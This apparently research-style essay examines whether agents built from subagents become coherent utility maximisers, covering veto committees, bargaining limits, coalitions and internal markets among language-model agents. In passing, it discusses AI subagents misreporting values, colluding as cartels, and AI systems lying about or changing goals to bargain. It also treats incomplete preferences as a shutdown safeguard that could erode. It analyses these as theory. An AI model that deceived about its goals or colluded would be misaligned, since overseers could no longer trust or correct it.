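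A group can be coherent without being efficient. If its rules require it to order plain cheese pizza every time, it is coherent, because its choices fit a ranking that puts cheese first. But it is inefficient if every member would rather have sausage.

### A committee with vetoes

Much of the debate goes back to John Wentworth's 2019 essay *Why Subagents?*. It responds to coherence theorems, according to which, roughly, a system either maximises some utility function or wastes resources. The classic example of waste is an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It will pay a little for each swap, so it can end up back where it started, but with less money.

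Wentworth argued that a committee whose members each have a veto avoids this trap, although it has no utility function. Every accepted change leaves each member at least as well off, so no series of changes can return the committee to its starting point with less money. Wentworth also argued that such a committee can reproduce the choices of any system with finitely many options and no cycles in its preferences. The earlier pepperoni and mushroom example needs only two members, but more complicated preferences may need more.

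Wentworth's main example was a financial market. Each trader refuses trades that would make it worse off, so the market is hard for outsiders to exploit. But which trades the market as a whole accepts depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders, and that depends on past trades. He suggested that human behaviour might also fit a committee better than a single maximiser.

### Trading vetoes away

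By 2023, Wentworth had changed his mind. A committee whose members hold vetoes can't be drained of its resources, but it can pass up sure gains. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had persuaded him that the members would sign contracts to avoid missing those gains. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) explains the argument using the example of two people, John and David, who share a pizza and score the toppings differently.

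| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

From time to time someone offers John and David a different pizza, and they accept only if both prefer it. Both like pepperoni more than mushroom, but John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell's contract requires each to give up that veto.

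In a simplified version, the two are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy. They then get one offer, which is anchovy if they have mushroom and pepperoni if they have anchovy. Without a contract, they refuse either offer and end up with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time. With the contract, they accept and end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time. Each of them gains half a point on average because pepperoni has replaced mushroom.

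If the two instead start with anchovy three times out of four, the same contract leaves David a quarter of a point worse off, because he gives up anchovy more often than he gains it. Wentworth and Lorell propose randomising the contract. If David gives up his veto with probability 1/3, the pair has anchovy as often as before, pepperoni again replaces mushroom, and each gains a quarter of a point.

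In the general argument, a group's preferences are "strongly incomplete" if it prefers one option to another but has no preference between either one and a third. Pepperoni, mushroom and anchovy form such a trio. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a randomised contract can then always shift some probability from the worse option to the better one. Once no such trio remains, the group can treat options it does not rank as ties and rank everything in a single order, which a utility function can represent. Members therefore have a reason to keep signing contracts until the group behaves like a utility maximiser.

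Wentworth and Lorell offer this as an intuitive sketch, not a rigorous proof. They concede that a group could end up with a worse arrangement than necessary if there is "some kind of bargaining breakdown".

### How private values can block the contract

In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, one reader gave two reasons to expect breakdowns. Contracts may take a lot of resources to make, and even if they took none, they may fail because of the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem. The reader added that contracts which disclose private information conditionally might avoid this problem, but would probably take a lot of resources too.

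The pizza contract avoids the theorem more simply, because it benefits both John and David whenever they both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, no matter how strongly. If each knows the other has this preference, neither has to reveal anything else. They are like a buyer and a seller who both know that a price of $50 lies between the seller's cost and the buyer's value.

Bargaining becomes difficult when John and David are unsure whether any contract would benefit both. In the earlier case where mushroom and anchovy are equally likely at the start, suppose David secretly scores mushroom at 1.6 and pepperoni at 1. If both give up their vetoes for certain, David now loses on average. But they could agree that John gives up his veto for certain and David gives up his with probability b. John's average gain is then b − 0.5 and David's is 0.7 − b, so any b between 0.5 and 0.7 benefits both. At b =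 0.6, each gains 0.1.

John and David face the same bargaining problem as a seller and a buyer. John's minimum of 0.5 corresponds to the seller's cost, David's maximum of 0.7 to the buyer's value, and b to the price. Suppose each knows only his own limit and thinks the other's is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. In the linear equilibrium of the sealed-price game, John asks for 0.58 and David offers 0.55, so they don't sign a contract. Even the procedure with the highest total gains would miss nearly 44% of the contracts worth signing.

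Wentworth and Lorell's test would not detect this waste. With David's new scores, he and John disagree about every pair among mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy, so the test treats the three toppings as tied. An expected-utility maximiser that scored three outcomes equally would not care about the odds among them, but John and David both prefer the odds under the contract they failed to sign. So a single ranking of guaranteed outcomes is not enough to make an agent fully coherent.

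Differing beliefs can cause the same trouble as differing tastes, and Wentworth and Lorell list them among the problems they leave open. With David's original scores, if John thinks the two starting pizzas are equally likely and David thinks there is a 90% chance of anchovy, John needs David to give up his veto at least 50% of the time, but David will agree to at most 22%. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might bridge such a gap. That could work for an honest difference of opinion, but David may also exaggerate his belief to get better terms.

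Even a contract that both sides want may be impossible to enforce. Another commenter imagined John and David slowly dying on a desert island, where a boat might come that can save only one of them. The commenter expected bargaining to break down and one man to kill the other. Both would do better to agree on a coin toss than to risk a fight, but the loser would have no reason to honour the result.

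### Thornley's objection

Elliott Thornley raised a different objection in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*. He had proposed incomplete preferences as a way to build AI systems that let people shut them down. An agent with no preference between two outcomes can decline to give anything up to make one of them more likely, so it might not resist a shutdown. If agents tend to complete their preferences, this safeguard could disappear.

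Thornley replied that Wentworth and Lorell had considered only one way of acting on incomplete preferences, which he called a myopic veto rule. An agent that follows it compares each offer with what it has now and ignores what might come next. Thornley proposed the "Caprice Rule" instead, which lets the agent choose freely between options it does not rank but requires it to look ahead and avoid any plan whose result it likes less than that of another available plan. If the agent has mushroom and knows that accepting anchovy will bring an offer of pepperoni, it accepts the anchovy. It therefore never ends up with mushroom when it could have had pepperoni, even though its preferences remain incomplete.

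Wentworth answered in the same thread that the rule requires the agent to know in advance which trades will be available. When someone offers John and David anchovy, they do not know whether an offer of pepperoni will follow. He also observed that in Thornley's examples the agent is indifferent to completing its preferences and never wants to keep them incomplete.

Thornley then extended the rule to uncertain offers. If there is a 50% chance that pepperoni will be offered next, accepting anchovy means accepting a lottery between anchovy and pepperoni. If the agent prefers the lottery to mushroom, it accepts. Thornley argued that if the agent has no preference between them, keeping the mushroom is not a mistake either.

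Another commenter disagreed, because accepting the anchovy leads to something better than mushroom half the time and to something the agent does not rank against mushroom the other half. Thornley answered with an example about careers. Someone may have no preference between working as an accountant and as a musician. That person need not give up accountancy for a gamble that will probably make them a musician but has a small chance of making them an accountant who earns one dollar more. Thornley added that a rule against refusing such gambles would lead to circular preferences.

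Thornley also questioned who would complete the agent's preferences. An agent that does not look ahead never learns what it missed, so it has no reason to change its preferences. In his view, Wentworth and Lorell's argument applies to a far-sighted designer who sets the preferences of a short-sighted agent. Even then, completing them may not help. Suppose that in half of all cases the agent goes wrong by choosing A over B, and in the other half by choosing B over A. If it chooses A with probability p, it goes wrong with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is one half for every p.

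*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a post from August 2023, supports Thornley's side with theorems. It argues that incomplete preferences don't force an agent to play strictly dominated strategies, which are strategies worse by the agent's own standards than another available one. But Thornley acknowledged that an agent indifferent to completing its preferences has no particular reason to keep them incomplete either, which remains a weakness.

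His objection seems strong for a single agent that makes and follows one plan, but weaker for a committee. Under the Caprice Rule, John and David may accept anchovy and then keep it, because as a pair they do not rank anchovy against pepperoni. That suits David but leaves John worse off than he was with mushroom. If John has a veto, he will agree to anchovy only once David has committed to accepting pepperoni later. So they still need a contract, and may fail to agree on one.

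### What an efficient market maximises

Soares presented his side of the dispute in a 2023 dialogue. He wrote both parts, based on real conversations, and supplied the concrete examples. Wentworth said the dialogue did not importantly misrepresent his views.

The dialogue's main example is a market with two traders, Alice and Bob, who own p peppers and m mushrooms each, in different amounts. Their utilities are

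- log₁₀(p) + log₁₀₀(m) for Alice, and
- log₁₀₀(p) + log₁₀(m) for Bob.

A logarithm to base 100 is half the logarithm to base 10, so Alice gives peppers twice the weight of mushrooms and Bob does the opposite. Wentworth argued that the market's decisions depend on who owns what. The dialogue's figures mistakenly swap the two traders' ideal holdings, but a simpler example shows the same thing. Suppose the market holds 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms, and an outsider offers 30 peppers for 30 mushrooms. If Alice owns nearly everything, the decision is effectively hers and she accepts, whereas Bob in the same position would refuse and prefer the opposite trade.

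Neither decision wastes anything, yet no single utility function over the total numbers of peppers and mushrooms fits both. Soares accepted this but thought a utility function over totals was the wrong thing to look for. He argued that a group's preferences concern who gets which goods, and that a group can reasonably distinguish between 30 more peppers for Alice and 30 more for Bob.

An efficient group can have a utility function over total goods if its members fix in advance how much weight each one's utility carries. The group divides any total to maximize the weighted sum of its members' utilities, and that maximum is the group's utility for the total. With equal weights, Alice gets two thirds of the peppers and Bob two thirds of the mushrooms, and the group refuses to swap 30 peppers for 30 mushrooms or the reverse. In a market the weights aren't fixed, because trades can make Alice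 richer relative to Bob, and the market's later choices then reflect her tastes more.

Soares and Wentworth disagreed more sharply about whether a group wastes gains. Wentworth imagined two offers. In the first, Alice loses a pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. In the second, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second, although accepting both would give the pair two extra peppers. Soares answered that sensible traders would accept both, and Alice would then give Bob a pepper, leaving each one pepper better off.

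Soares argued that subagents could bargain their way to coherence even without side payments. Suppose Alice and Bob know that they will receive one of two offers with equal probability: either Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, or the reverse. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each can expect to gain almost $500,000.

In both examples, everyone can see that a gain exists. But if only the offer of three peppers for two mushrooms arrives, whether it is worth accepting depends on how much Alice wants the peppers and how much Bob wants to keep his mushrooms. Alice has a reason to understate her gain, so that she owes Bob less compensation, and Bob has a reason to overstate his loss. Soares noted that utility functions alone do not settle how to split a gain, and that the parties also need to know what each considers fair. But even if they share an idea of fairness,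 they can still misstate their gains and losses.

A commenter on the dialogue argued that parts of a mind that deal with similar things may trade easily, but distant parts have to go through a chain of intermediaries, each of which needs a reason to cooperate. The commenter compared this to a villager in medieval France trying to send $10 to a villager in China. One important deal may succeed this way, but many different deals at once would be hard for the intermediaries to handle.

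By the end of the dialogue, Wentworth had moved partway towards Soares's position, but he still thought existing systems such as bacteria, markets and people often fail to take available gains. Soares agreed that many present-day optimisers are worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding sure losses, but he expected AI systems powerful enough to matter most for safety to be better at both.

### Coalitions without a merger

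Richard Ngo, who co-wrote the paper by Lee and colleagues, argued in a 2025 essay that subagents may not want to merge into a single utility maximiser. He started from the economist John Harsanyi's theorem that, under reasonable-seeming assumptions, if a group of expected-utility maximisers forms a larger one, the larger one's utility must be a weighted average of theirs.

Ngo applied this to two agents, Alice and Bob, whose utility is the amount of cake they get. The merged agent gives all the cake to whichever of them has the larger weight. If the weights are equal, it doesn't care how the cake is divided, so the slightest incentive could lead it to give everything to one of them. Alice and Bob could toss a coin to decide whose interests the merged agent will serve. But an expected-utility maximiser always finds at least one of two options as good as a coin toss between them, and the loser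 would want to break the agreement. Alice and Bob could also lie about their utilities before the merger.

For these reasons, Ngo proposed that subagents would form coalitions governed by incentive compatible procedures. His simplest example is the rule that one person cuts the cake and the other chooses a piece. For larger agents, he suggested

- prediction markets to combine the subagents' beliefs,
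- auctions to decide which subagent's plan to carry out, and
- votes to settle which goals to pursue.

He conjectured that utility maximisers who bargained over how to make decisions would often arrive at something like this, but called the work vague and tentative.

Cutting and choosing is fair but can be wasteful. Suppose Alice cuts a cake that is half chocolate and half vanilla. She cares only about chocolate, and Bob cares only about vanilla. If she knows Bob's taste, she separates the flavours, and both get everything they want. If she doesn't, separating them could leave her with no chocolate, so her safe choice is to put half of each flavour in each piece. Both then get only half of what they want.

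One commenter objected that two merging AI systems would refuse any arrangement if another were better for both. The commenter argued that this leaves only the arrangements of an expected-utility maximiser, perhaps chosen by a coin toss. Ngo replied that the existing agents can choose only arrangements they can build and trust. In a marriage, for example, it might be most consistent for one partner to make every decision while taking the other's wishes into account. The other partner would rightly fear that their wishes would eventually be ignored, so both keep some power and accept some inefficiency.

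Another commenter suggested that two AI systems could jointly supervise the construction of a successor and then hand their resources over to it. This would address the trust problem, since each could inspect what the successor would do. Ngo thought it would work only if the original systems had explicit utility functions to combine, which neural networks generally lack. He also pointed out that a system might lie about its goals, or even change them before the merger, to improve its bargaining position.

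A third objection was that "incentive compatible" is an empty requirement, because the revelation principle can turn any procedure into one where honesty is an equilibrium. This is correct as far as it goes, but the same principle extends the Myerson–Satterthwaite limit to every procedure a coalition might adopt, if its members can refuse and receive no outside subsidy. Ngo's coalitions can reduce the waste by choosing good procedures, but private values may still prevent them from eliminating it.

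Lee and colleagues have since given part of this theory a mathematical form. They model a subagent as a probability distribution, and its welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. They proved that if there are only two possible outcomes, two subagents with different distributions cannot combine in a way that helps one without hurting the other. Each subagent benefits when the group puts more probability on the outcome that subagent favours, so a compromise hurts both if they favour different outcomes, and if they favour the same one, it helps the more moderate subagent and hurts the more extreme one.

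With three or more outcomes, everyone can gain. Suppose two subagents each put 90% on sausage. One puts 8% on pepperoni and 2% on anchovy, and the other swaps those two figures. Their geometric average, rescaled to add up to 100%, puts 91.8% on sausage and 4.1% on each of the others. Each subagent's expected welfare rises from −0.375 to −0.360, because the average gives more probability to the outcome both like. An ordinary average leaves sausage at 90% and lowers each one's welfare to −0.417. Lee and colleagues proved that ordinary averaging can never make some subagents better off without making others worse off. They also proved that for some sets of subagents even the geometric average cannot benefit everyone, whatever their weights.

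The model leaves out misreporting, which could benefit a subagent. In the example, the subagent that likes pepperoni could claim to put 98% on sausage and 1% on each of the others. This would raise its expected welfare from −0.360 to −0.250 if the other subagent reported honestly.

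## Many small subagents compared with a few large ones

A subagent that gains by overstating its preference for sausage is much like a buyer who bids less than the good is worth to them. In a market, the incentive to misreport weakens as traders join. If the same is true inside a composite agent, many small subagents should lose less in bargaining than a few large ones. No published work seems to draw this inference, which rests on an analogy rather than a theorem about subagents. It holds only under fairly narrow conditions, and in some cases a few large subagents do better.

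### Computing time as an internal market

The analogy is closest when subagents compete for a resource that comes in separate units. Suppose a composite agent divides its computing time into slots. Some subagents hold a slot and others want one. A slot's value to a subagent depends on its current task, and only that subagent can judge it, so the value is private. The subagents pay each other in an internal currency. A holder may keep its slot and a buyer may decline to buy, which gives the participation constraint. The budget balances if nobody outside adds currency. The rules for exchanging slots are the mechanism.

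*IEMAS* (2026) describes a platform like this, where clients submit tasks, language-model agents offer to do them, and a double auction matches the two sides in each round. The cost, speed and quality of a language model's work vary unpredictably, so the platform forecasts them before each auction. The forecasts may also leave traders with less to misreport.

### Three arrangements of 24 subagents

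Suppose 12 subagents hold one slot each and 12 others each want one, and every subagent's value for a slot is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. They could all trade in one market or in 12 separate pairs. The 12 holders could also act as one large seller with the same private cost for every slot.

| Arrangement | Available gains | Realised at best | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One market, 12 buyers and 12 sellers | 2.88 | 2.875 | 0.17% |
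| Twelve separate pairs | 2.00 | 1.6875 | 15.6% |
| Twelve buyers and one large seller | 2.00 | 1.6875 | 15.6% |

The first row comes from Gresik and Satterthwaite's computations. An ordinary double auction does almost as well. The other two rows are the two-trader figures multiplied by 12, as in the earlier example of one seller with many units.

Moving from separate pairs to one market adds 1.1875 to the realised gains. Better matching accounts for 0.88 of this, and a planner who knew every value would gain the same amount by pooling the pairs. The remaining 0.3075, about a quarter of the increase, comes from the weaker incentive to misreport.

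Better matching requires slots that any buyer can use and values that differ between subagents, while better incentives require rivals.

### Whether small subagents misreport at all

The theorems assume that each trader chooses its bid strategically, which is doubtful for very small parts of an agent. The essay *Coalitional agency* suggests that AI subagents corresponding to broad worldviews might plausibly have situational awareness (an understanding of their own circumstances), but that this is less plausible for lower-level subagents. Parts that report their true values cause no bargaining loss, however many of them there are.

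However, a subagent can learn to misreport without understanding why misreporting helps it. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) built a market in which language-model agents buy an unfinished task, work on it and resell it. The language models don't change, but a small neural network attached to each one learns what the task is worth to that agent and what fraction of that value to bid.

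One of their learning rules lowers the fraction after every win and raises it after every loss. If each win cuts the fraction by about 10%, an agent that wins 20 times in a row then bids about 14% of what the task is worth to it. An agent with close rivals soon loses an auction and raises its bid again. Competition therefore limits misreports even among these simple learners, for much the same reason as in the theorems.

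### How many subagents deal in the same resource

A composite agent may have many subagents but few traders for any one resource. One subagent might need memory, another a camera, and a third access to a database. The next table divides the 24 subagents equally among separate markets, each for a different resource.

| Markets | Buyers and sellers in each | Available gains | Realised at best | Share lost |
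|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 and 12 | 2.88 | 2.875 | 0.17% |
| 2 | 6 and 6 | 2.77 | 2.75 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 4 and 4 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 1.5% |
| 6 | 2 and 2 | 2.40 | 2.26 | 5.6% |
| 12 | 1 and 1 | 2.00 | 1.69 | 15.6% |

Specialisation does not seriously harm incentives until only two or three traders remain on each side. The same figures apply if the subagents share one market but merge into a few traders of equal size, as with the large traders discussed earlier.

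A single missing rival can do more damage when work passes through several subagents in turn. Suppose one subagent summarises some documents at a cost of 0.1, and another turns the summary into an answer worth 1. If only one subagent can use the summary, it may offer just 0.05. The summariser would lose money at that price, so it stops writing summaries, and the composite agent loses the whole answer. If another subagent could turn the summary into something worth 0.9, the original buyer would have to offer about 0.9.

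Gemp and colleagues report this kind of failure in an artificial task designed to test it. When an agent was the only eligible buyer, the price collapsed and the agents earlier in the chain could not cover their costs. Markets of agents with similar roles but different costs and abilities worked much better, solving tasks at a high rate while leaving the agents a profit. Each auction sold a single unfinished task to competing buyers, so these experiments support the general point about rivals but don't test how fast the loss falls in a double auction.

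### Copies and shared goals

A designer might try to create competition by copying a subagent. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) studied this idea in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, using a society of simple agents that bid for the right to act in second-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

In one test, four agents could take actions worth 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The best agent could win with any bid above 0.6, so it had little reason to learn the exact value of its action. Adding a copy of each agent gave the best one a rival whose action was also worth 0.8, and the bids came closer to the true values.

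Copies can also prevent a bad equilibrium. Suppose two agents value acting at 1 and 2, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first agent wins and pays nothing, and the second would have to pay 100 to win. Neither wants to change its bid, even though the second values acting more. If a copy of the first agent also bid 100, the winner would have to pay 100 and would soon learn to bid less.

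For this to work, the copies must keep separate accounts. If they care only about their combined earnings, they have no reason to bid against each other, so they count as one trader. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) treats a group as a single agent when we can predict its behaviour by assuming its joint actions are rational and goal-directed. By this standard, 12 sellers that set their prices to maximise their combined earnings may be one large seller, however many programs they run on.

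The copies also have to compete for slots. If every copy can have one, a buyer can bid less than its copies without losing its slot to them, as in the earlier example of buyers who all share one value.

Suppose the designer splits the large seller in the third arrangement into 12 copies, each with one slot and its own account. The copies all know that a slot costs them c. Usually some buyers value a slot at less than c, so there are more slots than buyers willing to pay c. The copies then undercut one another until the price is close to c, and the market realises nearly all of the available gains of 2. The split removes most of the bargaining loss, but it doesn't raise the available gains to 2.88, because that requires sellers whose costs differ.

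Competition this strong leaves the copies with almost no profit. Gemp and colleagues argue that agents will stay out of a market if exact copies drive their expected profit to zero, since taking part carries some risk. They also point out that no self-interested agent would copy itself, because the copy would take its profits. A designer who controls the whole composite agent can ignore this second problem, but it remains in a market of independently owned agents.

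### Subagents that collude

Subagents with separate accounts may still agree to act together, and messages between sellers coincided with higher asking prices in the experiment with language models. Suppose all the sellers in a very large uniform market form a cartel that charges every buyer the same price. The cartel's most profitable price is 2/3, so a third of the buyers trade instead of half. This prevents the trades with gains between 0 and 1/3, which together make up 1/9 of the available gains. Adding more sellers doesn't reduce this loss if they all join the cartel.

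But to choose which members should sell, the cartel has to know their costs, and each member may misstate its own to get a larger share of the profit. The cartel then has its own bargaining problem. In a larger cartel, each member also has more rivals it can secretly undercut. For these reasons, more subagents may make collusion less likely, but the theorems on double auctions don't establish this because they assume each trader acts alone.

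### What the subagents pay with

Without a currency, the number of subagents makes little difference. A subagent that gets nothing in return for its slot will refuse to give it up, so the slots stay where they are even if a thousand others want them. Barter can help, but only when two subagents each hold something the other wants.

A currency also has to buy something its holders care about. In Chang and colleagues' society, its value ultimately comes from the reward for completing the task. The last agent in a chain receives the reward, and the others earn their share by selling their work to the next agent.

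The theorems also assume that a trader can always pay what a unit is worth to it. If a subagent values a slot at 0.9 but has only 0.2 in its account, it loses to one that values the slot at 0.5 and can pay more. A rich subagent may then control a large share of the computing time because of past successes, even when others have a better use for it. Adding subagents does not correct this if most of them are poor.

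Creating extra currency to resolve disagreements can distort the market. In one version of Chang and colleagues' auction, the buyer paid the second-highest bid, the seller received the highest, and the system created the difference. A winning agent could raise its bid without paying more, and the higher bid made the previous agent's work look more valuable than it was. In a test where the agents had to move right along a row of positions to reach a reward, this led the agent for moving left to bid more than the agent for moving right.

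### Subagents that cannot refuse

The parts of a single neural network can't leave if they dislike a decision, and neither can modules that an engineer has wired into a larger program. If such parts still misreport, the expected-externality mechanism of d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet can put every slot to its best use, whether there are two subagents or 24. The bargaining loss then disappears from all three arrangements. The possible gains are still 2.88 in a single market, compared with 2 in the others, so the only remaining advantage of having many subagents is better matching.

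Rauba and colleagues describe multi-agent systems as having a principal, who wants a task done, and agents that hold private information. They measure "agency loss", the distance between the outcome the principal wants and the one the agents achieve. A principal can reduce this loss by changing the rules or offering incentives, and it might also subsidise trade.

Making trade fully efficient takes a much smaller subsidy in a single market. With 12 uniform traders on each side, a subsidy of 0.24 is enough. With 12 separate pairs or one large seller, the required subsidy is 2, though it recovers gains of only 0.3125.

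If the principal issues the internal currency, it can create more to fund the subsidy. But with more currency and the same amount of computing time, each unit buys less, so the subsidy works like a tax on the savings of every subagent that holds currency. Subagents that are free to leave may refuse to hold it.

### When the composite agent can take only one action

The strongest objection to the analogy is that a composite agent often has to choose one action for all its subagents. A robot can't turn left for some subagents and right for others. If every subagent has a veto and they must share the action's cost, adding subagents can make agreement almost impossible, as in the joint project where 20 participants lost 90% of the available gains.

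One reply is that a single action may consist of steps that subagents can trade. Chang and colleagues built a system in which agents bid at each step for the right to make the next change, and the winner sells the result to the highest bidder for the following step. They tested it on images of handwritten digits that had been rotated and shifted. The agents had to choose two corrections from six so that a fixed program could recognise the digit. Together, the agents averaged 0.933, where 1 means that the program was always right.

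This works because each agent cares only about its own earnings. An agent that loses an auction gets nothing, whatever the winner does, so the right to act is a private good, like a slot of computing time. John and David can't divide their choice of pizza this way, since whoever loses still has to eat what the other chooses.

Even then, an auction can work if there are two subagents with equal claims. Suppose each favours its own plan and would gain nothing from the other's. Each subagent's value for its own plan is private and drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If they don't agree, a coin toss decides, so a subagent whose plan is worth v expects v/2. In the auction, both submit bids, and the higher bidder carries out its plan and pays half of its bid to the other subagent.

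In equilibrium, each bids two thirds of what its plan is worth. To check this, suppose one subagent bids as if its plan were worth r. It wins with probability r and pays r/3 when it does. When it loses, it receives a third of what the other's plan is worth. Its expected payoff is

r · (v − r/3) + (1 − r²)/6,

which is highest when r = v. An honest subagent therefore expects v²/2 + 1/6. This exceeds the v/2 it would expect from the coin toss by at least 1/24, so neither ever wants to refuse.

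The more valuable plan always wins, so private information causes no loss. If the plans are worth 0.9 and 0.3, the bids are 0.6 and 0.2. The first subagent pays 0.3 and keeps 0.6, compared with an expected 0.45 from the coin toss. The second receives 0.3 instead of an expected 0.15.

The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem does not rule this out, because neither subagent starts with full control. A seller has an incentive to overstate its value and a buyer has an incentive to understate it, but here neither subagent knows whether it will buy or sell. When their claims are equal, the two incentives offset each other.

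The difficulty returns when several subagents favor the same plan. Suppose one subagent values its plan at 0.9, while 12 others each value a rival plan at 0.1. The rival plan is worth 1.2 in total and should win. But each of the 12 would like the others to pay for the winning bid, as in the joint project. If they bid separately, none offers more than 0.1, so the less valuable plan wins.

One large subagent representing all 12 could bid for them. Breaking decisions into tradeable steps therefore favours many small subagents only if most of the benefit of each step goes to whoever pays for it.

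### When a few large subagents do better

Two large subagents may also know each other well. Jørgensen and colleagues mention that AI agents may interact with copies of themselves or have access to each other's parameters, the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves. Even imprecise knowledge of this kind can reduce bargaining losses, as competition does.

Suppose a buyer and a seller have uniform values between 0 and 1, and each can see the first decimal of the other's value. If the buyer's value is 0.6-something and the seller's is 0.4-something, they can trade at 0.5 without further bargaining. Private information can block a worthwhile trade only if the first decimals are the same, which happens one time in ten, and then the possible gain is a tenth as large as usual. The best mechanism therefore loses a hundredth of the usual 15.6%, or 0.16%. Two subagents that know this much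 about each other do as well as 24 that know only the distribution, though they don't get the benefit of better matching.

Large subagents can also combine many deals into one. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) gives patent portfolios and labour contracts as examples of negotiations that cover several items at once. Suppose each of the 12 pairs trades a different resource, so they can't form a single market. The 12 buyers could merge into one large subagent and the 12 sellers into another, and the two could negotiate a single contract for all 12 resources.

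The expected-externality mechanism shows why it helps to cover several resources in one contract. With a fixed payment that splits the average gain equally, a buyer that values a resource at v expects a payoff of v²/2 − 1/12. If the contract covers only one resource, the buyer refuses whenever v is below 0.41, which happens 41% of the time. If it covers several, the buyer refuses only when its total expected payoff is negative. With independent values, this happens about 8% of the time for six resources and 2% for 12, and the seller refuses equally often.

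Refusals then waste at most about 2% of the available gains, compared with 15.6% for separate pairs. The 2% figure is approximate because the payments would need a small adjustment to account for subagents that refuse. The mechanism also requires a designer who knows the distributions.

Combining deals helps because high and low values tend to cancel out. That doesn't happen if one private number determines the value of every item, as it did for the large seller with a single cost. Merging subagents can therefore make bargaining easier when they hold many unrelated pieces of private information, but it makes bargaining harder when it removes competition and leaves one important piece of private information.

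Finally, total participation costs are higher with many small subagents. Gemp and colleagues note that ready-made language models estimate poorly how likely they are to succeed and what the work will cost them, so every agent in their market has to learn its own valuations. Suppose taking part costs each subagent the same amount, whatever its size. A market of 24 small subagents then realises 2.875 minus 24 times that cost, while two large subagents that value all 12 of their slots equally realise 1.6875 minus twice the cost. The large subagents do better once the cost exceeds about 0.054, which is 45% of the average small subagent's gain from trade. If the large subagents know each other's values and realise the full 2, the threshold falls to about 0.04.
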